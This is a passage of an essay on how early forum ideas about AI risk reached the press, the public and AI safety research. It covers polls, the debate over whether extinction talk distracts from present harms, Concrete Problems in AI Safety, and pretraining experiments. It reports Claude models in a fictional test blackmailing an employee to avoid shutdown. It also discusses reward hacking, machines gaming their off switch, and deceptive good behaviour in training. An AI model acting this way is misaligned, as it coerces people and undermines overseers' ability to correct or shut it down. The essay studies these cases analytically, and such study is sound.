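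| AI box | Mailing-list arguments and the games of 2002 | One of several methods of control, each with its own weaknesses |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Yudkowsky in 2004 | Credited to him and compared with other goals, such as doing what is morally right |
| Tool AI | Karnofsky in 2012 | One of four types of system, alongside oracles, genies and sovereigns |

Bostrom answered Karnofsky that a program that searches widely for solutions may find one its users never wanted, even if nobody designed it as an agent. Yudkowsky had made a less precise version of this argument in the comments.

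Bostrom's added care is clearest in his treatment of takeoff. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, but he set out what would have to be true for each, so a reader who sided with Hanson could accept the framework and use different estimates. He also warned in the preface that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong".

In the acknowledgements, Bostrom thanks Yudkowsky, Hanson, Tallinn, Legg, Hassabis, Musk and dozens of others. This is good evidence that he knew them or had heard their comments, but the citations in the text are better evidence of which ideas he took from whom.

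### Whether academics would have got there anyway

The central worry predates the forums. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote in *Science* about machines that are hard to stop once started. He warned that anyone who used one had better be sure it had "the purpose which we really desire". Good described the intelligence explosion at about the same time. Russell and Norvig asked what would happen if AI research succeeded in the first edition of their textbook, published in 1995.

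Omohundro is a less clear example. He derived his "drives" from the economic theory of rational choice, and could have done so without reading SL4. But he had presented related work at the institute's Summit in 2007, a year before his paper appeared, so he had some contact with the community.

Some academics thought of the problem independently, but very few followed it up. In the more than forty years between Good's 1965 article and Omohundro's paper, no university department specialized in the subject. Karnofsky looked for a field with the relevant expertise and concluded that none existed. The risks mixed technical and social questions, and no branch of computer science needed to answer them for its ordinary work.

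That would probably have changed as AI improved. Neural networks advanced quickly from 2012, and Burden credits those advances and Bostrom's book for the research and money that followed. Engineers who train a system by rewarding it soon find that it can earn the reward in ways they didn't intend, so they would have met a small version of Wiener's problem at work. They would have had less reason to start with the risk of human extinction, or to start before the systems were impressive. The forums' most plausible effect was on timing, because donors, two research organizations and a book were already there when the technology began to work.

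### The second half of 2014

Karnofsky skimmed *Superintelligence* before it came out in July 2014. He thought its message was very similar to what the institute had been saying for years without much success, but stated more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it.

Karnofsky was wrong, and he later explained how this changed his mind in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) and at more length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. Stuart Russell agreed that aligning a machine's values with ours was a problem. The critics had no compelling rebuttal, and none of the AI researchers whose criticisms Karnofsky saw used his distinction between tools and agents. He had moved to San Francisco in 2013, and friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. The silence came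 mostly from lack of interest or fear of looking unserious, not from quiet disagreement as he had assumed.

Much of this is evidence about experts rather than AI, since the arguments had hardly changed. But Karnofsky also gave a technical reason. After learning more about systems trained by trial and error, he now thought that an effective agent might be easier to build than an effective tool, and that people might not be able to see how either one reached its answers. By 2016 he was recommending the cause to donors.

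Elon Musk brought the book a far larger audience. In June he told a television interviewer that he had invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on AI, not to make a profit. In early August he recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he told an audience at MIT that AI was probably our biggest existential threat, and that by developing it "we are summoning the demon". He compared its makers to the man in the story who is wrongly sure that he can control the demon with a pentagram and holy water.

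Elon Musk's comparison of building AI to summoning a demon fits the old argument about confinement quite well, since the summoner relies on a pentagram to contain the demon. But it fits the rest of the theory badly because demons are malicious, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky had spent a decade arguing that AI could be dangerous without malice. In January 2015, Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, through the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had helped to found.

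## What the press and the public took from the forums

After 2014, a journalist could write about AI risk from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* without reading the mailing-list archives. Two long pieces from 2015 relied mainly on the book and gave Bostrom most of the credit. Each kept some of the earlier qualifications and left out others.

### Wait But Why and the handwriting robot

In January 2015 the blogger Tim Urban published the second half of a series on AI on his site, Wait But Why (2015). He mentions paperclips only briefly and instead uses the example of Turry, a small company's AI that practises handwriting one friendly note to customers, as often and as well as it can. At Turry's request, the engineers break a company rule and connect it to the internet for an hour. A month later, tiny machines release poison gas everywhere at once. Turry then covers the Earth with stacks of notes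 and sends out probes to write more.

Turry is a version of the paperclip maximizer that produces handwritten notes, and Urban explained the theory behind it better than most. He credited orthogonality to Bostrom and showed why a machine with a harmless-sounding goal would try to acquire resources and keep itself running. He told readers that nobody serious was warning about evil machines, and that "friendly" did not describe an AI's personality.

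Urban wrote that an AI's motivation is "whatever we programmed its motivation to be", which leaves out goals that nobody chose. Turry, the AI in his story, could have developed such a goal, since it learns from thousands of automatic ratings of its handwriting. He also counted Turry as a Friendly AI until it became dangerous, because it had done no harm. Yudkowsky had reserved the term for machines whose goals would stay good as they grew more powerful. Yudkowsky had also written in 2002 that a boxed AI could "probably" take over a human mind, while Urban called any human attempt to contain a superintelligence "laughable".

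Urban's post first gave a date for superintelligence as his own estimate and later attributed it to experts. He cited a 2013 survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, and superintelligence a 10 percent chance of following within two years and a 75 percent chance within 30. Urban guessed that the median expert would give even odds of it following within 20 years, and added this to 2040 to get 2060. He called this a ballpark figure, but later wrote that "the median expert put that moment at 2060", a date the survey had not asked for.

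The same survey suggested that a very fast takeoff was unlikely, but Turry's takeoff is very fast. Urban also reported that Bostrom thought a fast takeoff was the most likely kind, when Bostrom had said only that a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one. People who knew the subject still praised the series. In *Wait But Why*, a post for the Future of Life Institute, Guan (2015) called it "a perfect primer for the layperson".

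### Bostrom in The New Yorker

In *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) was more interested in where the ideas came from. He described the Extropians at some length and wrote that Bostrom's contribution was to bring philosophical rigour to "a messy corpus of ideas" from the margins of academic thought. Yudkowsky appears only as the unnamed "primary founder" of the Singularity Institute. The paperclip example does not appear, but Bostrom talks about genies whose wishes turn out to be curses, much like his 2003 warning to be careful what you wish for.

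Khatchadourian kept several qualifications that other writers dropped. He quoted Good's condition that the first ultraintelligent machine must be docile. Urban ended by unconditionally calling superintelligence "the last invention we'll ever make". Khatchadourian also quoted Bostrom's admission that many of the book's points were probably wrong, and the endnote that adds, "I don't know which ones."

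He was less careful with Bostrom's arithmetic. In his account, Bostrom imagines a future with "trillions of digital minds" and gives it a 1 percent chance. Bostrom then concludes that reducing the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of 1 percent would be worth a hundred billion times a billion present-day lives. But with a trillion minds, the expected gain is

10¹² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰ lives,

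or practically nothing. The stated conclusion needs about 10⁴² minds. Khatchadourian may have meant "trillions" loosely, but the argument depends on that number, and readers who see only "trillions" can't tell how much they are being asked to accept.

Ten years later, Yudkowsky and Soares reduced their own argument to six words in the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title includes the condition that somebody builds a superintelligence but omits the condition that they build it with methods and understanding much like today's. It also has none of the doubt in Bostrom's preface. A blogger responded to the book by bringing up Roko's basilisk, which moved the discussion even further from what Yudkowsky and Soares had argued.

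### The case against the subculture

Other writers thought the ideas' origins mattered most. *The Origin of Tech Species*, a conversation between Keep and Douglas published around the release of the film *The Force Awakens*, traced much of Silicon Valley's thinking to the Extropians list. Keep complained that Bostrom's "extremely flimsy transhumanist visions" now had money and mainstream press coverage. Douglas admitted that tracing such connections could make a person paranoid and did not want to give them too much weight.

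Critics could also distort the ideas. Keep said AI researchers expected that a machine making only "rational" decisions would be helpful, which is close to the view Yudkowsky had abandoned by 2003.

The quarrel intensified in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. In May, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In June, the journal Nature told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". A week later, according to *Big bang, low bar*, a defence of taking the risk seriously, The Washington Post called the danger "purely hypothetical" and derived from "thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture". This is a fair description of the paperclip maximizer's origins but a poor one of Wiener and Good, who had made the central argument from well inside the scientific world.

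The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres developed the criticism most fully in 2024. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), they argue that these movements continue the eugenics tradition, rely on its ideas about IQ, and offer a choice between utopia and apocalypse. In their account, fear of the apocalypse drives members to build superintelligence first. *Whose Safety?* adds that the humanity these movements promise to save does not really include Black and marginalized people. The science writer Adam Becker has made related criticisms.

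Parts of this are well supported. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were Extropians, LessWrong's early members were nearly all men, and DeepMind found its first major investor at a conference about the dangers and promise of AI. Bostrom's arithmetic also shows why critics worry that present harms will be neglected, since almost any such harm looks tiny beside 10⁴² future minds.

An argument can be right even if it comes from a narrow group. People on the forums also disagreed about a great deal, so listing seven movements together can make their members look more united than they were. And people don't have to accept longtermism to object to AI that could kill them.

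*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) offers some evidence on whether values divide the two sides. The study used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and 87 optimistic ones. The guests disagreed mainly about forecasts and cause and effect. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and Yampolskiy both regarded extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expected breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a lasting lead, as Hanson had argued in 2008.

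This is evidence against the idea that the dispute is mostly about a subculture's values. It is weaker evidence about values the guests shared, because an assumption nobody questions won't show up as a disagreement. Speakers also left more than 40 percent of their value judgements unstated, so the models had to infer them.

### The case for vivid examples

Defenders of the thought experiments can point to the years when hardly anyone would discuss AI risk. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that academics had avoided the subject because they did not want to be confused with "flaky, crackpot type of things". A story about a robot that writes notes gives newcomers something specific to question, and Urban's readers could at least see which steps they rejected.

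An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the "wonderful stories" in books by Bostrom and Tegmark made catastrophe "a very easy thing to talk about", but that this didn't mean it was where the greatest risk lay. Vivid stories can draw attention to unlikely dangers as well as neglected ones.

It also hasn't made many people act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) concluded that campaigns about extinction had failed to mobilize people for long. They blamed people's reluctance to think about death, their difficulty imagining exponential growth, and the lack of any obvious link to their own lives. Public concern rose more when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health.

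In a poll of 3,008 American voters in May and June 2026, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Twenty-five percent thought extinction likely and did not name AI, while about 2 percent did both. Roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction therefore named AI, so they were hardly more likely than other voters to treat it as a political priority.

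### Testing the claim about distraction

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each step in the argument that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. One version holds that warnings about superintelligence make AI sound impressive, which attracts investment and so draws attention away from the harm AI already does. The paper suggests that ChatGPT may have attracted the investment instead, and that rapid development then made people worry about extinction. Even if the warnings did increase investment, that would not show that people neglected present harms as a result.

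Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on individuals. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They recruited participants through the survey company Prolific and balanced the samples for ideology and gender.

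Each participant saw five headlines with opening lines about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the headlines would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely that was within ten years, and how serious it would be.

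The table shows by how many points the headlines about existential risk changed these ratings. The P value is the probability of a result at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many hypotheses the researchers tested.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
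| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

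Only the drop of 0.42 points in the second study looks like distraction, and it narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The larger third study did not replicate it. The 95 percent confidence interval calculated from that study's unadjusted P value is roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as the earlier one is unlikely. In every group, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

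This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about governments and funders. A participant can rate both kinds of risk eight out of ten, but a minister with limited time or a foundation with a limited budget has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and cites other researchers who argue that influential policy agendas can hide harms that are already well documented.

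People stated the finding more strongly as they repeated it. In the text of their paper, Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction. Its title says flatly that the narratives "do not distract". In a press release from the University of Zurich, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, then said that Hoes had checked the claim about distraction and that it "simply is not true".

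Some people have also feared that near-term problems would distract from long-term risks. In 2015 Khatchadourian asked Bostrom about researchers' growing interest in privacy, unemployment and driverless cars. Bostrom was dismayed and said he feared this interest would "swallow up the concerns for the longer term".

### What Americans say they fear

By 2026 most Americans were telling pollsters they worried about AI and human survival, but the size of the majority depended on the question.

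*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), released on 30 September, found that 38 percent of respondents were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll from the same month. In another survey, YouGov asked about "a technology" without naming AI.

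| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Politico | The chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds said at least "moderate", including 17% "almost certain" |
| YouGov | Concern that a technology will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
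| The Argument (reported by Jain) | Whether AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% said likely |

A person could consistently be in the 73 percent but not the 27 percent, since people worry about many things they consider unlikely. Headline writers have been less careful. In Landymore's headline, most Americans are "terrified", although the poll's respondents were judging a probability. In Jain's, a quarter of voters expect possible extinction and don't care.

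### Where the concern came from

None of these figures shows where people got the idea. Someone who answers "very concerned" may have read Urban, seen *The Terminator*, used a chatbot or heard a scientist on the news, and many people have done several of these. The forums' ideas may also have reached people through scientists and journalists who did not mention the source, so even asking people directly might not reveal the forums' influence.

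Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022, then rose to 52 percent in 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. Films about murderous computers and blog posts about paperclips were around for the whole period. They could help to explain why more than a third of people were already more concerned than excited, but they can't easily explain a rise of 14 points in one year.

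ChatGPT's spread and the scientists' warnings fit the timing better, but they came so close together that annual polls can't separate their effects. Their effects may also have combined, since a warning about powerful AI is easier to believe after using a chatbot. Pew's question is about daily life, so some of the increase may have nothing to do with extinction.

The experts interviewed in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* mostly blamed science fiction for the public's picture of AI. They are well placed to describe the stories in circulation, but their opinions don't measure what the public took from those stories. Hoes and Gilardi provide better evidence for the influence of news, because they assigned headlines to people at random. Reading five headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The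 effect was small, and the experiment doesn't show how long it lasts or whether a paperclip story would have a larger effect than a scientist's warning.

Recent events also matter. Quinnipiac introduced its results by mentioning "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". Landymore wrote that an Anthropic researcher had just resigned, accusing the company of "gambling with our lives", and that Amodei had called for American companies to slow down together. In the Politico poll, only 26 percent thought AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt.

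Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about AI agents doing so by themselves. Fifty-two percent chose humans and 33 percent chose AI agents. Urban had told his readers that experts considered malicious people the lesser danger, because such people would lose control of a superintelligence just as well-meaning ones would. If the public had learned its fears mainly from the forums, more people would probably have chosen AI agents than humans.

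## What AI researchers kept, translated or rejected

AI researchers needed problems they could run experiments on. From about 2016 they kept two of the forums' ideas nearly unchanged: that designers can easily give a machine the wrong goal, and that machines with very different goals would seek the same means of achieving them. They rewrote other ideas in the terms of machine learning. They mostly gave up on the Singularity Institute's old plan to design a provably Friendly AI before anyone else built an unfriendly one.

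### A cleaning robot in place of a superintelligence

Amodei, Olah and colleagues did much of the rewriting in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Dario Amodei, the lead author, had questioned the idea of Friendly AI in 2011. He and his coauthors complained that public discussion of AI accidents dwelt on extreme cases, such as a superintelligence with the wrong objective. They argued that discussing accidents didn't require such cases, and that relying on them could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. Their own example was an office-cleaning robot.

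"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defined an accident as a harmful and unexpected result from a system whose designer intended something else, and it listed five research problems. Three of these have close counterparts on the forums.

| Research problem | On the forums | In the office |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | A machine takes the Earth apart because only paperclips count | The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route |
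| Reward hacking | A machine rewarded for signs of happiness makes smiling mannequins | A robot rewarded for seeing no mess closes its eyes |
| Distributional shift | A network meant to find tanks learns to tell cloudy days from sunny ones | The robot uses harsh factory cleaners on an office floor |

The remaining two problems come from the practice of training machines. A robot can't ask people about every stray object it finds, so it has to learn from occasional answers (scalable oversight). It also shouldn't have to put a wet mop in an electrical socket to learn that this is dangerous (safe exploration). The superintelligences in forum stories usually already know such things.

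The passage on side effects repeats much of the old paperclip argument, including the claim that a machine might cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" in its task. If designers penalized a robot for changing things, it would try to stop everyone else from changing things too. They could instead compare the robot's effects with what would have happened if it had done nothing, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may hurt somebody.

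Amodei and colleagues also considered limiting the robot's influence, using a standard measure of how precisely an agent controls its surroundings. Under this measure, a button that cuts off power to a million homes gives the robot only one bit of influence, because the robot can only press it or not. None of these remedies worked as stated, but researchers could easily test improved versions in simulation, for example by putting an agent in a room full of vases, rewarding it for moving a block, and checking whether it learned to avoid breaking the vases without being told to.

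This translation changes what the idea claims, though openly and for stated reasons. The forums' argument was about a machine that nobody could stop, whereas somebody can switch off a robot that breaks vases. *Concrete Problems* keeps parts of that argument. It suggests safeguards such as a "trip wire", a deliberate weakness that reveals a cheating machine when the machine exploits it, but warns that a capable enough machine might see through it. It also says that MIRI had studied some of the same problems "at a more philosophical level", without much attention to modern machine learning.

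Some critics thought the researchers had translated too little. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the problems with real cases to find what the definitions missed. In *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), Andrus, Dean and colleagues wanted the field to move on from narrow thought experiments about paperclip-maximizing robots and compare ways AI might fit into society. The same complaint could be made about the cleaning robot example, which leaves out the employer who saves on wages and the human cleaner who loses a job.

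The simplest definition of AI safety is any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, including research on biased algorithms. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that this definition conflicts with how the field's own researchers and organizations think and talk.

### Arguments over instrumental convergence

Researchers made the idea of instrumental convergence more exact by asking whether a machine would let people switch it off. Burden describes a result by Nate Soares and others. For example, suppose finishing its task is worth 10 to a machine. It will try to stop anyone from pressing its off switch if being switched off is worth 5, but will try to get somebody to press it if being switched off is worth 15.

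Setting the value of being switched off at exactly 10 doesn't solve the problem, because the machine can then use the button as insurance. It could take a gamble that is worth 20 half the time and nothing otherwise, and get itself switched off whenever it loses. The expected value is ½ × 20 + ½ × 10 = 15, more than the 10 it would get by doing the job properly.

Ben Garfinkel questioned a different step, the inference from possible machines to the machines people will build. An aeroplane with 20 windows that could open would have 1,048,576 arrangements of open and closed windows, and all but one would leave at least one window open. Passengers still have little to fear, because designers choose the arrangement with every window closed. Similarly, even if most possible goals would lead a machine to seize resources, engineers might notice the tendency in weak systems and remove it from later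 ones. Burden thinks this is a fair point but doubts that it removes the danger, because a machine might learn to hide the tendency before anyone corrected it.

The argument for AI risk no longer required a sudden takeoff, which Yudkowsky had considered central. Paul Christiano, another author of *Concrete Problems*, described a future in which companies and governments gradually hand more work to AI systems that pursue slightly wrong measures of success, such as fewer reported crimes instead of fewer crimes. In this scenario, people lose control over the course of many years, without any single machine quickly becoming far more capable than the others.

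### One claim, from 2003 to 2026

In his 2003 dispute with Hibbard on the SL4 mailing list, Yudkowsky described the failure of a machine rewarded for signs of happiness as a "nice, invisible, silent kill." He wrote that the machine would "appear to work" until it had the power to replace people with mannequins, or for as long as it expected to lose a fight with humans.

Researchers would now separate two claims here. The first, about generalization, is that good behaviour in training may not carry over to situations that training didn't cover. The second, about deception, is that the machine behaves well in training because it has worked out that misbehaving would not yet benefit it.

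*Concrete Problems* restates the claim about generalization using two ranges of situations, p₀ for those a system trains on and p* for those it meets in use. Tests drawn from p₀ cannot show how the system will behave in situations that occur only in p*. Suppose a system never misbehaves in training, but one in a thousand of its later tasks is of a new kind, and it misbehaves in a fifth of those. It will then misbehave 200 times in a million tasks. The paper also restates the mannequin example without a superintelligence, in a single sentence saying that a machine whose reward depends on a person may have an incentive to "coerce or harm them".

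*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined a failure of generalization in Anthropic's Claude models. In one fictional test, a model handling a company's email learned that an employee who was having an affair was about to shut it down. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. The Claude 4 models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats. That had been good enough for models used mostly for chat, but it did not reliably carry over to situations where a model could use tools and act on its own.

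The researchers first generated dilemmas like those in the test, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did nothing wrong, and trained on them. Averaged over three tests, this reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. Training on transcripts in which the model also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3 percent, and a larger set of these transcripts reduced it to about 1 percent. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered other situations.

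Another set of conversations, in which a user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, carried over much better. About 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this material improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of cases resembling the test, and the resulting model also did best overall in the audits. Most of the benefit depended on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent, barely better than with no extra training.

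The experiment supports the claim about generalization, since a model can score nearly perfectly on a safety test and still misbehave elsewhere. It also bears on Hibbard's objection that a brilliant machine would not make such an obvious mistake. In one transcript, the model writes that its plan "could be considered blackmail" and then carries it out, so recognizing the problem did not prevent the misbehaviour. But the advice conversations are evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Yudkowsky's claim, because training on them improved behaviour in very different situations.

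These results don't test the claim about deception. Nothing in them suggests that the models behaved well in training while waiting for a chance to misbehave. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the failure to a gap in the training. Their models also had no chance of overpowering anyone, and a test caught the failure, so it was neither invisible nor silent.

The 22 percent rate comes from scenarios that the researchers built to tempt the model, so it doesn't show how often Claude would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. The original test was also meant to persuade people, and the paperclip thought experiment had served much the same purpose. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted in Willison (2026), says the point of the test was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", including policymakers who had never considered the risk.

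### What happened to the proof

The proof that the Singularity Institute had wanted is very hard to give for systems that learn their behaviour from data, because nobody writes down the goals that the proof would cover. Amodei and colleagues noted that engineers had formally verified the entire US system for preventing aircraft collisions, but that formal verification was often impossible with modern machine learning. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, adds that testing can't provide a guarantee either, because no finite number of tests can cover everything a general-purpose system might meet.

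The ambition to prove AI safe lasted longest in the phrase "provably beneficial", which Andrus and colleagues found AI safety researchers still using in 2021. Anthropic's researchers instead find a kind of misbehaviour, guess the cause, try remedies on a small scale, apply the best one to a full model and watch for surprises. They write that their audits can't yet rule out catastrophic actions by a model, and that aligning a superintelligence remains unsolved. Their approach is closer to Legg's view in 2011 that nobody can make a thing safe without understanding how it will work. The change shows that researchers found proof impractical, but they may still need it to make AI safe.

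The other half of the old plan, building powerful AI first, has lasted better. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, leaders of AI companies argue that they must build it quickly, before less careful people do. The young Yudkowsky also wanted to build it quickly, though for different reasons.

### A field with its own institutions

AI safety researchers also kept some of the forums' habits. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied these habits in an ethnographic paper about the field's "epistemic culture", the shared practices by which a group decides what it knows. They argue that several overlapping communities have merged into one. These include effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to the distant future.

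Their method was to examine the places where members meet and work, and to ask how each one keeps the community's ideas in circulation. An abstract on the website of Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, lists four such mechanisms:

- building a community online, through forums and career advice
- forecasting the progress of AI
- research on AI safety
- competitions with cash prizes

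Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who worries about the ethics of AI. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and uses the advice there to choose a career. Years later, while working at a company that builds language models, the student still reads safety papers on the same forums and realizes how far the community's ideas have spread. Money helped them spread faster. In 2022 a fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid for many of the community's projects. FTX went bankrupt that year, but the community survived.

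Their main criticism is that the community's moral convictions and its claims to knowledge support each other, so outsiders need to understand both before relying on either. They add that members now work in companies, universities and policy organizations, so the community stays influential despite criticism. The paper explains well how ideas spread, but it can't show whether they are wrong. It also deliberately excludes other communities, including AI ethics researchers, so readers can't tell whether AI safety is more closed than they are. The paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* that had its own position to argue. According to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's contributors included Émile Torres, and its editors' theme was the power of a few industrialists over what computer scientists can say.

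Transformer's article, by the journalist Celia Ford, criticizes the field from a friendlier position. Much of the field's money comes from a few donors, above all Coefficient Giving, which has spent more than $205 million on the subject since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder. Many of the field's researchers live, work and go out with one another in the same few cities, and some publish first on LessWrong. Joining the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's more selective offshoot, requires the trust of existing members, and even a job in alignment research isn't enough to get in.

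Ford reports two problems with this. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers reinvent existing methods. Other researchers warn that people who expect machines to scheme may be too quick to see scheming, much as some scientists fifty years ago read too much into apes' use of sign language.

The field's defence is that universities left it little choice. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, told Ford that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel when somebody is "trying to recruit you to their religion". Karnofsky looked for an academic field with the relevant expertise in 2012 and found none, which supports the defence.

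But it explains how the field came to work outside universities better than why the field should stay there. Saphra says academia now has plenty of students who want to work on the subject. In 2023, Krueger asked researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual places, and one answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

Some people who replied to Transformer thought the criticism was out of date. One wrote that most graduates of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, publish at major conferences, and that the British government's AI Security Institute had worked hard to involve academics. Another doubted that universities would do better in a fair comparison.

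In Navaie's pilot sample of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With so few papers, the true share citing such a check could still be as high as 28 percent. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations. One person did all the coding. The sample included no papers from the rest of machine learning, so it can't show that alignment researchers check less than others do.

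### When the warnings become training data

Companies train language models on text from the web, including stories about murderous computers and technical papers on how AI might deceive people. A text written to warn people about AI may therefore teach an AI how AIs behave. Researchers call this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training text about AI affects a model's answers about how an AI would behave. They compared four small models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens, that differed only in that text. For one model, they removed nearly all discussion of AI and hostile non-human minds, such as HAL 9000, replacing about 9 percent of the main training text. For two others, they kept everything and added about 1 percent of invented documents; one model's documents showed AIs behaving badly and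 the other's showed them behaving well. They asked each model 4,174 questions about what an AI assistant would do, each with one acceptable and one harmful answer. The harmful answer always offered something useful for many goals, such as resources or avoiding shutdown, so the test is built on instrumental convergence.

| What the model had read | Harmful answers, questions from articles | Harmful answers, questions from textbooks |
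|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without AI | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The invented documents covered the same situations as the questions from articles, so the results on those questions could come partly from practice on the test. The documents contained nothing that matched the textbook questions, so the drop from 40 to 6 percent on those is the strongest result in the table.

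The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model that guessed would give the harmful answer half the time, so a rate of 51 percent may reflect guessing as much as a tendency to choose harmful answers. The extra bad examples made no difference on the textbook questions. After all the models had the same further training in safe and helpful behaviour, the model trained on the extra bad examples did better than the one trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training can correct bad behaviour more easily if a model has already seen clear examples of it.

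The gap between the first two rows is better evidence that existing writing about AI has an effect, but it can't be attributed to the forums specifically, because the filter also removed news, films and ordinary discussion of AI. The models were far smaller than commercial ones, and the researchers could afford only one training run of each kind. The hypothesis draws heavily on online writing. Tice and colleagues say their paper would not exist without essays by several people, two of whom blog as nostalgebraist and janus.

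Kutasov and colleagues reached a similar explanation for the blackmail. They think the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved like an AI character in one, a pattern it had most likely learned from science fiction. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more when the scene gave it another name. They therefore trained older Claude models on invented stories about AIs that behave admirably. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations, with a narrator explaining the AI's reasoning.

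About 14 million tokens of such stories reduced misbehaviour significantly. A larger collection, which also included documents about Claude's constitution, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Adding some 12,000 stories to the documents cut misbehaviour to between a third and three-quarters of its level with the documents alone. The researchers don't know which feature of the stories matters, and think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work. Their results don't prove that science fiction caused the problem, since good examples could help a model whatever the cause of its misbehaviour.

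These findings make the evidence for instrumental convergence harder to interpret. One model's stated reason for blackmail was that it could not pursue its goal if it were shut down. Omohundro had predicted in 2008 that machines would reason this way, but a model trained on his argument, or on a story based on it, might be repeating it. If so, its behaviour is poor evidence that a machine would reach the same conclusion unaided, though the blackmail is just as harmful.

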